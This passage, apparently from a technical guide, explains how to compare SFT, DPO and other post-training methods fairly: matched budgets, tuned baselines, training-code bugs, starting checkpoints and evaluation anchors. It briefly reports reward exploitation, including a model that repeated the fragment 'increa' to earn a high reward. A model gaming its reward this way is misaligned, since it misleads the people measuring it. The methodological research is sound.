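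When the preferred responses come from a stronger model, the new model may improve just by imitating it. SFT on the stronger model's responses tests this explanation. For one stage of training, *Olmo 3* (2025) paired preferred responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. SFT on the larger model's responses lowered the score on every evaluation task, so imitation can't explain the strong gains that DPO on the pairs brought in mathematics and coding.

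The source of the responses should also match across methods. If the SFT model imitates crowdworkers and the DPO model learns from pairs written by a leading AI model, the comparison tests the two sources as much as the two methods.

### Prompts, examples, cost or compute

*Fixing It in Post* (2025) explains that training methods are difficult to compare cleanly because each algorithm can use only certain kinds of data. Researchers can still match the prompts, number of examples, annotation cost or computation, but rarely all four.

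Matching the prompts matters because a method can score higher just by training on prompts that are more like the test. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, pooled the prompts from two helpfulness datasets and divided them at random between SFT and preference training. They never used a prompt in both stages because early experiments suggested that reusing prompts gave poorer results. Within each task, they also used the same kind of source, either people or AI models, for both methods' data.

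Matching the number of examples is simple, but the two methods use different kinds of example. A demonstration is a response that an annotator writes, while a preference example is two responses and an annotator's judgement of which is better. With GPT-4o as the annotator, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference judgement. Ten thousand demonstrations therefore cost $23, and ten thousand judgements cost $11. If each method has a budget of $23, preference training gets almost 21,000 judgements.

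Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates for human annotators of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per judgement. By these figures, a demonstration costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a judgement, although they give the range as 1:1 to 2:1. Because the prices are close, matching datasets by number of examples gives similar results to matching them by cost, but this doesn't hold for synthetic data.

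The methods differ more in computation. Training on a response takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so if running the model on one response is one unit, SFT takes three units per response. DPO takes eight units per pair of responses, or 2.7 times as much, because it trains on both and also runs the reference policy on both. PPO takes even more because the model has to write new responses throughout training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that InstructGPT used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO, about 12 times as much.

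Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, estimate that training costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example for models with one to eight billion parameters. That is negligible compared with the cost of human annotation, so a team that pays annotators should match annotation costs for both baselines. Compute becomes more important when the data are free or the method is PPO.

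A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical training settings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that DPO did worse than SFT when the two shared every setting, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. DPO usually needs a learning rate about ten times smaller than SFT does. Raghavendra and colleagues, for example, used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO.

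Unequal training time can also skew the comparison. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), DPO did not beat SFT on a model with 350 million parameters. However, SFT had two full passes through its data and DPO had less, and many of the preference labels were unreliable. The result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare with equal training and cleaner data.

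### Dividing one budget between SFT and preferences

Raghavendra and colleagues asked how a team with a fixed number of examples should divide them between SFT and preference training. They tested four tasks, which were summarising, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. They used budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and gave 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget to SFT and the rest to preference training, mostly with DPO. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the study took more than 1,000 training runs.

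With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, a mixture of SFT and preference data did better, often when most of it was preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. A baseline with a badly chosen split can therefore appear to need four times as much data. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

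Applying DPO directly to an untuned model, without any SFT, brought little or no improvement in the smaller models. In the larger ones, it eventually helped with summarization and instruction following but did little for mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues then fixed the total at 10,000 examples and gave SFT 10%, 1% or none of them. Moving up to 10% of the examples to SFT improved results on mathematics by 15–20%, while instruction following improved more gradually.

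They attribute this "cold start" problem to the format of the responses. The untuned model often gave a bare answer even when the prompt asked for numbered steps. DPO penalises departures from the reference policy, which was the same untuned model, so it discouraged the change the task needed. Reducing the penalty helped slightly, as this explanation predicts.

One problem was to find the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, with the heels priced at $33 and $66. The untuned model answered $200. After training on 1,000 SFT examples, the model set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After further training on 9,000 preference pairs, it reached the correct answer of $104. The model trained on 10,000 preference pairs without SFT also wrote numbered steps, but it kept repeating the same meaningless line.

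The mathematics pairs came from a Llama model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, which the preference budgets do not count. DPO without SFT did poorly even with this uncounted help, which strengthens the finding. The poor result also means that DPO on an untuned model is usually too weak a baseline for a new method that claims to make SFT unnecessary. Researchers should also compare such a method with the usual sequence of SFT followed by DPO, using the same total budget.

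The exact split matters less. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models, of up to 14 billion parameters, and budgets of at least 5,000 examples. On most tasks, splits across 55–75% of the possible range reached 90% of the best score. They also used a small model to choose the split for a larger one from the same family. They tried five splits on the small model and chose the middle of the range that came within 5% of its best score. In 94.3% of cases, that split also came within 5% of the larger model's best score. The difference between two algorithms may be smaller than these margins of 5 or 10%, so a comparison should use the same split for both.

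This advice applies to budgets measured in examples. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how to divide computation between training stages. There too, SFT alone is best when the budget is small. But with the amount of pretraining fixed, a larger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split towards SFT, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues found that more data favoured preferences. The model is far simpler than a real assistant, but it suggests that a split chosen for one kind of budget may not suit another.

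### Adding DPO to an SFT model

Many papers train an SFT model, continue training it with DPO, and compare the result with the original SFT model, so the DPO model has a larger total budget. Feng and Pilanci did this when testing their own method, COALA, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. Their SFT and DPO baselines are useful even apart from the COALA results. The scores below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4, with GPT-4o as judge.

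| Model | EduFeedback, SFT / DPO | IMDb film reviews, SFT / DPO | UltraFeedback, SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% / 24.2% | 8.4% / 24.3% | 6.2% / 17.7% |
| Dolphin-7B | 17.4% / 34.7% | 16.2% / 33.9% | 14.9% / 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% / 40.7% | 8.2% / 21.8% | 7.4% / 18.9% |

DPO was well ahead in all nine cases. Without SFT first, it often did no better than SFT alone, much as in the cold-start experiments. The DPO models in the table were trained with SFT and then DPO, so the table shows what DPO adds to an SFT model. It doesn't show that a team with a fixed budget should spend it on preferences.

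DPO also used 3.6 to 3.7 times as much computation as SFT for these three models on EduFeedback, according to Feng and Pilanci's measurements. Their absolute figures look far too low. The 2,851 trillion operations they report for SFT on Llama-3.1-8B would cover only about 60,000 tokens, or about one token per pair in the 59,000-pair training set. The ratio is more plausible, since a simple count of operations gives 2.7, which isn't far off. Training an SFT model for several more passes through its data would show how much of DPO's lead comes from extra training.

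DPO's lead over SFT was smaller with human raters than with the AI judge. In a blind survey, 107 people chose among responses from COALA, DPO, SFT and another preference method, ORPO. On EduFeedback, 28.8% of the choices went to DPO and 16.6% to SFT, so DPO received about 63% of the choices that went to either one. The automatic scores for Llama-3.1-8B imply that DPO would beat SFT about 85% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. The two figures may come from different prompts and models, but the human result is a reason not to take the size of the automatic gap literally.

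### Choosing the starting checkpoint

Dolphin-7B had the highest SFT score on every dataset, probably because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The checkpoint (saved version of a model) that researchers start from determines what their comparison measures.

When preference training starts from an SFT-only checkpoint, any gain over that checkpoint comes from the preference training, and two methods that start there have the same training history. DPO normally also uses the starting checkpoint as its reference policy, so if two methods start from different checkpoints, their reference policies usually differ too.

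Many experiments instead start from a released "Instruct" model that has already had preference training. The new method then adds another round of training to a process whose data and settings are often secret. Matrenok and colleagues argue that this gives a biased picture. Developers tune their released models carefully to balance many abilities, and further training on a narrow set of chats can raise the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct while making it worse at things the experiment doesn't measure. They therefore used only models that had been through SFT but not preference training. One of these was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, so a model with "Instruct" in its name hasn't necessarily had preference training.

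Starting from an Instruct model can also weaken the SFT baseline. Geng and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 24.9 on AlpacaEval 2, and trained it on preference pairs written entirely by weaker models. DPO raised the score to 26.3, while SFT on the preferred responses reduced it to 8.9. Part of that drop may have come from SFT undoing the model's earlier preference training. The 17-point gap between DPO and SFT therefore exaggerates the benefit of DPO, which improved on the starting model by only 1.4 points.

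There are still good reasons to start from an Instruct model. Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether weak data could improve a stronger model, so they needed a strong one to start with. Many developers also adapt released Instruct models and need to know whether another round of training helps. A gain is harder to achieve on a model that has already had good preference training, so it can be more impressive. The claim should then be that the method improves this particular model, and the evaluation should include abilities the new training might have damaged.

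For the main test of their training recipe, Geng and colleagues switched to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the SFT-only checkpoint of an openly documented model. They kept the prompts from the original Tülu 3 recipe and changed only how they produced the preference pairs. The original recipe used responses from much larger models and used GPT-4o to judge them. The new recipe paired responses from a three-billion-parameter model with responses from a model half that size, and always preferred the larger model's response. The two recipes gave about the same average score over 11 benchmarks. Because both started from the same checkpoint, this is good evidence that the preference data from the smaller models was as useful as the original data.

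Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets in the same way in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They fine-tuned base Llama and Qwen models on one SFT dataset, then ran DPO from the resulting checkpoints with the same training settings each time. The Llama checkpoint averaged 50.09 over 14 benchmarks. DPO raised this to 53.96 with TuluDPO and 51.39 with UltraFeedback, but only to 50.44 with HelpSteer. If each dataset had been tested on a different starting model, readers couldn't have told whether the data or the model caused the differences.

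Even so, Djuhera and colleagues did not equalise the sizes of the datasets, and they suggest that HelpSteer did poorly partly because it is small. A developer can use their results to choose a complete dataset, but testing which data are better per example would require samples of equal size.

Researchers no longer have to train an SFT-only checkpoint themselves. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public models with separate checkpoints for successive stages, including Tülu 3 8B and several OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models. Researchers still need to check the order of the stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the sequence for Apertus 1.5 8B as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. The checkpoint just before DPO has already had reinforcement learning, so a researcher who wants an SFT-only starting point needs the checkpoint before that.

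## Tuning and checking every baseline

A comparison can mislead even when it includes the right baselines, trained on matched data, because a baseline can score lower than it should. Researchers usually try many settings for their own method and investigate when something goes wrong, but they may run the baseline only once, with default settings. The wrong prompt format, an unsuitable sampling temperature or a bug can lower its score further. A low baseline score makes the new method look better, so researchers have little reason to investigate it.

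### Unequal searches

Every training method has hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate or the β in DPO. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so researchers train several versions of a model and keep the best one. If they train more versions with one method than with another, they are more likely to find good settings for it, but also more likely to get a high score by luck.

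Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score by luck, even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a method's true win rate is 40% whatever the settings, and measured win rates vary around this with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, one run will score 40%, the best of four about 42%, and the best of 54 about 44.6%. Luck on this scale could easily produce a lead of two or three points, but it can't explain DPO's lead of at least 16 points over SFT in the comparison by Matrenok and colleagues, where only DPO had 54 attempts.

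Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the same symbol can mean different things in different methods. SimPO, a preference method without a reference policy, minimises

$$L_{SimPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Here |*y*| is the length of a response in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should win. Dividing by length turns total log-probabilities into averages per token, which are much smaller, so SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO. With γ = 0.5 and β = 2, the model reaches the target margin once the preferred response's tokens are, on average, about 1.3 times as probable as the rejected response's. With β = 0.1, they would have to be about 150 times as probable.

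Researchers who tune both DPO and SimPO therefore search a different range of β for each. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tried 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO but 2 and 10 for methods that divide by length. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Setting β to 0.1 for both would seem to treat them equally but would give SimPO a value at least twenty times too small.

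### Many algorithms with shared settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in about 240 training runs. All the runs used one code base, OXRL, so differences between code bases could not affect the results. The runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the three online reinforcement learning algorithms ran only on the two smallest. The models trained on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems with numerical answers, and the main test used other problems from the same collection.

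The table shows the accuracy of SFT, DPO and three related preference methods. The main score counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. The last column extracts answers more leniently.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | 7B model, lenient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 75.8% | |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
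| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SFT was the best of these five methods on the 1.5B model and SimPO the worst, but the two swapped ranks on the 7B model. A team that chose its strongest baseline by testing on a small model could therefore end up with the weakest one at full size.

Size may not be the only reason for the reversal. With lenient matching, SimPO drops from first to fourth on the 7B model, so its lead came largely from well-formatted answers. All the methods used the same learning rate, 0.000001, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT and five times higher for DPO. SFT's gain of only 0.6 points on the 7B model may therefore reflect a poorly chosen learning rate. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Li found that LoRA made little difference on the 3B model, so it probably didn't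 cause the reversal.

In a separate experiment on the 1.5B model, Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants of it, with five random seeds each. A seed is a number that controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. ORPO had the highest average, 4.1 points above plain DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. That would usually count as significant, but 19 tests at the usual 5% level produce about one false positive by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so required a p-value below 0.0026. By this standard, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

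Li's results are good evidence against large gains from changing the DPO loss, but weaker evidence against small ones. With five runs each and a typical spread of about 2 points between runs, a variant needed a lead of roughly six points to pass. SimPO's poor result may not reflect how well the method works, since Li lists its β as 0.1. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults and argues that tuning probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

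Li found that the code that shuffles the training data had not been using the random seed, so separate runs were often identical. For example, DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. After Li fixed the fault and repeated the main comparison at that size, DPO's average fell to 49.1%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. In the experiment with 20 versions of DPO, 12 each had the same final loss with all five seeds, so it is unclear how many of those 100 runs were independent.

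OXRL can't show how the methods would compare in a preference evaluation, because no judge compared their responses. On the 1.5B model, the gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but about half a point on harder mathematics and on general reasoning tests, so the choice of algorithm hardly mattered outside the training task. Li used one set of shared settings instead of tuning each method, so the results may be far from the best each method can achieve.

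### Equal search budgets on assistant data

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using models with two billion parameters. One of their tasks used the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences that Bai and colleagues collected, and another was summarisation. Every algorithm got the same amount of tuning, a search over three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations. Two of the hyperparameters were the learning rate and the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third was specific to the algorithm, and the team consulted the methods' inventors about which values to try.

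They then compared the best version from each search with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates against SFT, according to the larger of two AI judges:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 68% | 75% |
| REINFORCE | 67% | 64% |
| PPO | 59% | 58% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 58% | 68% |
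| IPO | 51% | 69% |

REINFORCE and GRPO are simpler reinforcement learning algorithms than PPO. The "baseline" in REINFORCE with baseline is an expected reward that the algorithm subtracts from each score, not a model for comparison. Best-of-n cloning works much like expert iteration.

IPO tied for second place on summarisation but was hardly better than SFT on the assistant data. Spangher and colleagues still list it among the consistently best algorithms, so a researcher who relied on that list could choose a weak baseline for an assistant. PPO did worse than DPO on both tasks even with an equal tuning search, so beating PPO alone would not show that a new method is better than the alternatives.

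The exact order of the top methods means little because each win rate, measured on 200 prompts, has a margin of error of six or seven points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The version of DPO in this study collected new preferences during training, so its results may not apply to ordinary DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset.

A search can also be unfair even when every algorithm gets the same number of trials. On the assistant data, 13 of the 16 algorithms with listed settings did best at a learning rate of 0.0000001, the lowest value tried. When the best value is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, so researchers should extend the range.

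The team first filtered its runs by reward and by word overlap with reference summaries. Such filtering can favour models that have learned to exploit the reward. Some runs got high rewards with repetitive text, and one model answered a summarisation request by repeating the fragment "increa" until it reached the length limit. Someone should therefore read a sample of responses before choosing the settings.

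### Starting models measured too low

Even a baseline that needs no training can get the wrong score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and compared the scores reported for the starting models with official figures or standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported scores that were much too low. In several cases, the model's score after reinforcement learning was lower than the starting model's properly measured score.

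One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by 21.4 points. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper notes that the starting score was 49.4%, whereas other measurements put it at 64.3%. The table recalculates the gains from the higher figure.

| Reward during training | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
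|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 78.2% | 13.9 points |
| The model's majority answer | 26.5 points | 75.9% | 11.6 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 74.0% | 9.7 points |
| Random | 21.4 points | 70.8% | 6.5 points |
| Correct format only | 16.4 points | 65.8% | 1.5 points |

Random rewards originally appeared to produce about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Measured from the higher starting score, they produce less than half, and rewarding the format alone produces almost no gain.

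These corrected gains are only estimates, because the scores before and after training come from different evaluation set-ups. A better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. To settle this, researchers would have to run both models through the same set-up. The original team later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that their results held across several prompts. They also found a prompt that improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, which shows how much a starting score can depend on wording.

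The 64.3% figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much such choices matter. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Setting the limit on response length too low cut off long solutions before the answer. Models tuned to follow instructions did worse without their chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's. Some untuned models, however, may do better without one. Giving every model the same format and temperature can therefore handicap some of them, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best settings for each.

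Some gains remained even when the starting models were measured properly. Three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. All three still scored below the official instruction-tuned version, which anyone could download and which scored 82.9%.

### Faulty training software

Software bugs can weaken a baseline without anyone noticing. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined papers that reported better results from mixing SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage than from SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues traced much of the apparent advantage to weak SFT baselines and found two bugs in widely used training software.

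The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that several training frameworks use. To save memory, researchers often split each batch of examples into smaller micro-batches, add up the updates calculated from each, and change the model once. When DeepSpeed kept part of this process in the computer's main memory, only the first micro-batch had any effect. With eight micro-batches per update, for example, the model would have learned nothing from seven eighths of the data.

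The other bug gave some tokens too much weight. SFT should average the loss over all response tokens, but the software averaged it within each small batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one batch has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty method gives 1.5, because each token in the first batch counts nine times as much as one in the second.

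With both the averaging bug and the DeepSpeed bug, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 over six tests. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A separate framework without either bug gave 53.8. The mixed methods ran in a framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the scores of the SFT baselines they were compared with.

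Poor settings can weaken a baseline as much as bugs can. One of the papers had trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate a tenth of what the others used and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this, SFT scored 48.3. With the usual settings it scored 53.8, which cut the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

On six mathematics tests, corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0, and the best mixed method averaged 53.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. However, the same mixed method scored higher on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Mixed training might also help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of these papers tried.

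Both lessons from reasoning research also apply to assistants. The bugs were in general SFT code, in frameworks that developers also use to train assistants, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Sampling settings matter in conversations too, as they did in the MT-Bench tests by Zhao and colleagues.

The error may differ in size and direction in assistant research, though. An automatic mathematics test can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, while a human judge may overlook the format or even prefer it. Preference training also usually starts from the SFT baseline, so an SFT bug weakens both models, and the gap between them could grow or shrink. If the preference-trained model starts from a sound public checkpoint and only the SFT baseline comes from faulty code, the comparison favours preference training, as the earlier comparison favoured the mixed methods.

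### A procedure for fair tuning

The first step is to set the same search budget for every method, including SFT. The budget can be a number of runs or an amount of computation, and it should include informal trials from the new method's development. Each method needs a range of hyperparameter values that suits it. A full search of the ranges in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* would try 15 combinations for DPO and 60 for SimPO, so even careful searches can be unequal.

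Yuan and colleagues used a search small enough for most teams to run. For each baseline they reproduced, they tried all four combinations of two learning rates and two values of β. Their own method, HyPO, changes how DPO treats pairs on which the reference policy prefers the rejected response. In DPO, the training signal from such a pair weakens once the model prefers the rejected response less strongly than the reference policy does. HyPO treats the reference policy as neutral on these pairs, so the signal stays stronger.

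HyPO beat all the tuned baselines, but it also had the advantages of a reference policy already trained with SimPO and a loss that required a larger margin. On two Llama models, Yuan and colleagues found that HyPO scored an average of 8.9 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and 4.7 points higher without these two additions. They also ran HyPO and DPO from the same checkpoint with settings chosen for DPO, and HyPO won 55.9% of the direct comparisons. This is the best evidence for the new loss because nothing else differed between the two models.

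A DPO baseline with a SimPO-trained reference policy would also have been useful. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Pre-DPO*. They train a model with DPO or SimPO, then use it as the reference policy when they train the original model again with DPO. They tuned every preference method in two stages, searching first for the best β or γ at a fixed learning rate, then for the best learning rate. With five values of each, this takes about ten runs instead of the 25 needed to try every combination, but it can miss values that work well only together.

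Pre-DPO improved on the DPO and SimPO baselines by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. Because those baselines were properly tuned, this modest gain is more convincing than a larger gain over an untuned model would be. However, Pre-DPO trains twice, so a DPO baseline with twice the usual training would help show whether the new reference policy or the extra computation produced the gain.

The prompts used to choose settings must not appear in the final test. Otherwise, the final score of the best of many runs will still include the luck that helped it get chosen. *OR Else* (2026) describes the common practice in larger projects, where the reward model has its own training, validation and test data, and reinforcement learning and the final evaluation use different prompts. A small project can set aside a few hundred prompts for choosing every model's settings, sampling temperature and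 prompt format.

Fresh prompts remove luck only from the evaluation, so researchers should also retrain each method with its chosen settings and several new seeds. They should report the average and the spread rather than the best run. Three training seeds, the number Limozin and colleagues used, are a reasonable minimum when runs are expensive. For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation at least ten times. On a 30-question test, one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Researchers can also check that different seeds produce different losses, since identical losses may indicate a fault like the one in OXRL.

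Before comparing any methods, researchers should run a public model through their own evaluation and check its score against the published one. For a win rate, the prompts, anchor, judge and judging instructions must all match the published test. A gap of several points suggests a wrong template, a short length limit or some other fault. Researchers should also check the SFT training code, for example by training the same model in a second framework, as Limozin and colleagues did. Copying a baseline score from another paper skips these checks. One of the papers on mixed methods copied its SFT scores from an earlier paper, and those scores were faulty.

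### Comparing at equal distance from the starting model

Two well-tuned methods can still differ in how far they move the model from its starting point. Too much preference training, like too large an n in best-of-n, can make responses worse by exploiting errors in the reward or the preference data. One method may therefore win only because it stopped at a better point. Using the same β doesn't prevent this, because it can produce different amounts of change in different algorithms.

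Researchers can measure the change as the KL divergence from the starting model. They sample *N* responses from the trained model and calculate

$$\hat{D}_{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) - \log \pi_{start}(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the trained model and −52 under the starting model, it contributes 12 nats to the average. Researchers save each model at several points in training, or train it with several values of β, and plot the win rate against the divergence. A method whose curve is higher throughout achieves a higher win rate at the same divergence from the starting model.

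In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used such curves to compare online preference training, in which the model keeps generating new responses to be judged, with offline training on a fixed dataset. Online training achieved higher win rates at the same divergence from the starting model, so its advantage did not come simply from moving further from that model. The models in the study are now old, but the method is still useful.

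Best-of-*n* can go on the same plot. Its divergence from the starting model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1024. Because this divergence is low, best-of-*n* often looks very good on the plot, which doesn't show the extra compute it needs to generate responses.

Two methods can produce equal divergence but change behaviour by different amounts, because the total grows with the length of the response and a harmless change of style can add as much as a serious change of content. Comparing methods at equal divergence is most useful for explaining why one algorithm beats another. A developer choosing an assistant for users should compare each method at its best settings, however far these have moved the model.

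## Choosing the model that everything is compared against

After building and tuning their baselines, researchers still have to choose which model to compare the others against in the preference evaluation. If the judge compares every model with the same one, called the anchor, the choice of anchor affects how precisely the evaluation measures the differences between models, and sometimes which model comes out ahead. Many researchers leave this choice to the developers of a public benchmark, who picked an anchor to suit the models of the time.

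### The anchors in use

AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, kept AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts. At first it also kept AlpacaFarm's anchor, Davinci003, which was well matched to the models of the time. By late 2023 the best models were beating Davinci003 more than 95% of the time, and AlpacaEval 2 switched to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models available.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, with an early version of GPT-4, GPT-4-0314, as the anchor. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) still used both benchmarks' default GPT-4 baselines.

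Version 2 of Arena-Hard has 500 hard prompts, mainly on programming and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. It uses a separate baseline model for each set.

| Benchmark | Anchor | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| First AlpacaEval | Davinci003 | Replaced |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | Training studies in 2026 |
| Arena-Hard, first version | GPT-4-0314 | Studies in 2025 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | o3-mini | October 2026 |
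| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2026 |
| WildBench | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat | Studies in 2025 |
| Chatbot Arena | None | October 2026 |

The best models' scores against these anchors are getting closer to the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 models' scores against GPT-4-0314 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest average is 0.79, for o1-mini from September 2024. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports high scores against the newer anchors too, with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8% against o3-mini on the hard prompts and 92.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. Since o3 dates from April 2025, the leading models of late 2026 probably score higher still.

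A baseline that is out of date for the leading models can still suit smaller ones. The best of the eight-billion-parameter models that Matrenok and colleagues trained with DPO scored 47.7% on AlpacaEval 2, nearly even with the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. This helps explain why academic studies of training methods, which mostly use small models, still use that benchmark.

WildBench compares each model with three anchors of different strengths, so that at least one is likely to be a reasonable match. Chatbot Arena has no anchor. It sends each visitor's prompt to two anonymous models drawn at random (Willison, 2025). Each model is therefore compared with many others, and new models keep joining the pool, so the pool doesn't go out of date as a fixed anchor does. The site, now called Arena, added Mistral Large 4 to its text leaderboard on October 8, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).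 The disadvantage for a research team is that this approach needs a great many votes, on prompts that the team doesn't control.

Human-written responses can also serve as the anchor, as in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test. They make the result easy to interpret, and no company can change or withdraw them. But the significance of a win over them depends on how good the writing is. The summaries in that test came from Reddit users summarising their own posts, so DPO's 61% win rate does not show that it summarised better than a skilled editor. As models improve, they may also beat human-written anchors so often that the comparison no longer separates them, and somebody has to write new anchors whenever the prompts change. At the $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration that Raghavendra and colleagues cite, responses to 750 ordinary prompts would cost at most $750. Expert answers to hard programming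 questions would cost far more.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used the preferred response from each test pair as the baseline. Different language models wrote these responses, so the baseline's strength varied from prompt to prompt.

### What a lopsided match hides

Suppose model A beats an anchor 70% of the time and model B beats it 60% of the time. A's odds of beating the anchor are 70/30, or 2.33, and B's are 60/40, or 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's odds of beating B are 2.33/1.5, or 1.56, so A should win about 61% of direct comparisons.

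Now suppose the anchor is much weaker, and two models beat it 97% and 96% of the time. Their odds of winning are 32.3 and 24, a ratio of 1.35, so the better model should win about 57% of direct comparisons. Its Elo lead is 52 points, two thirds of the 77-point lead in the first example, even though the gap in win rates has shrunk from ten percentage points to one.

| Win rates against the anchor | Implied direct win rate | Lead in Elo points |
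|---|---|---|
| 51% and 50% | 51% | 7 |
| 71% and 70% | 51% | 8 |
| 91% and 90% | 53% | 20 |
| 97% and 96% | 57% | 52 |
| 99% and 98% | 67% | 122 |

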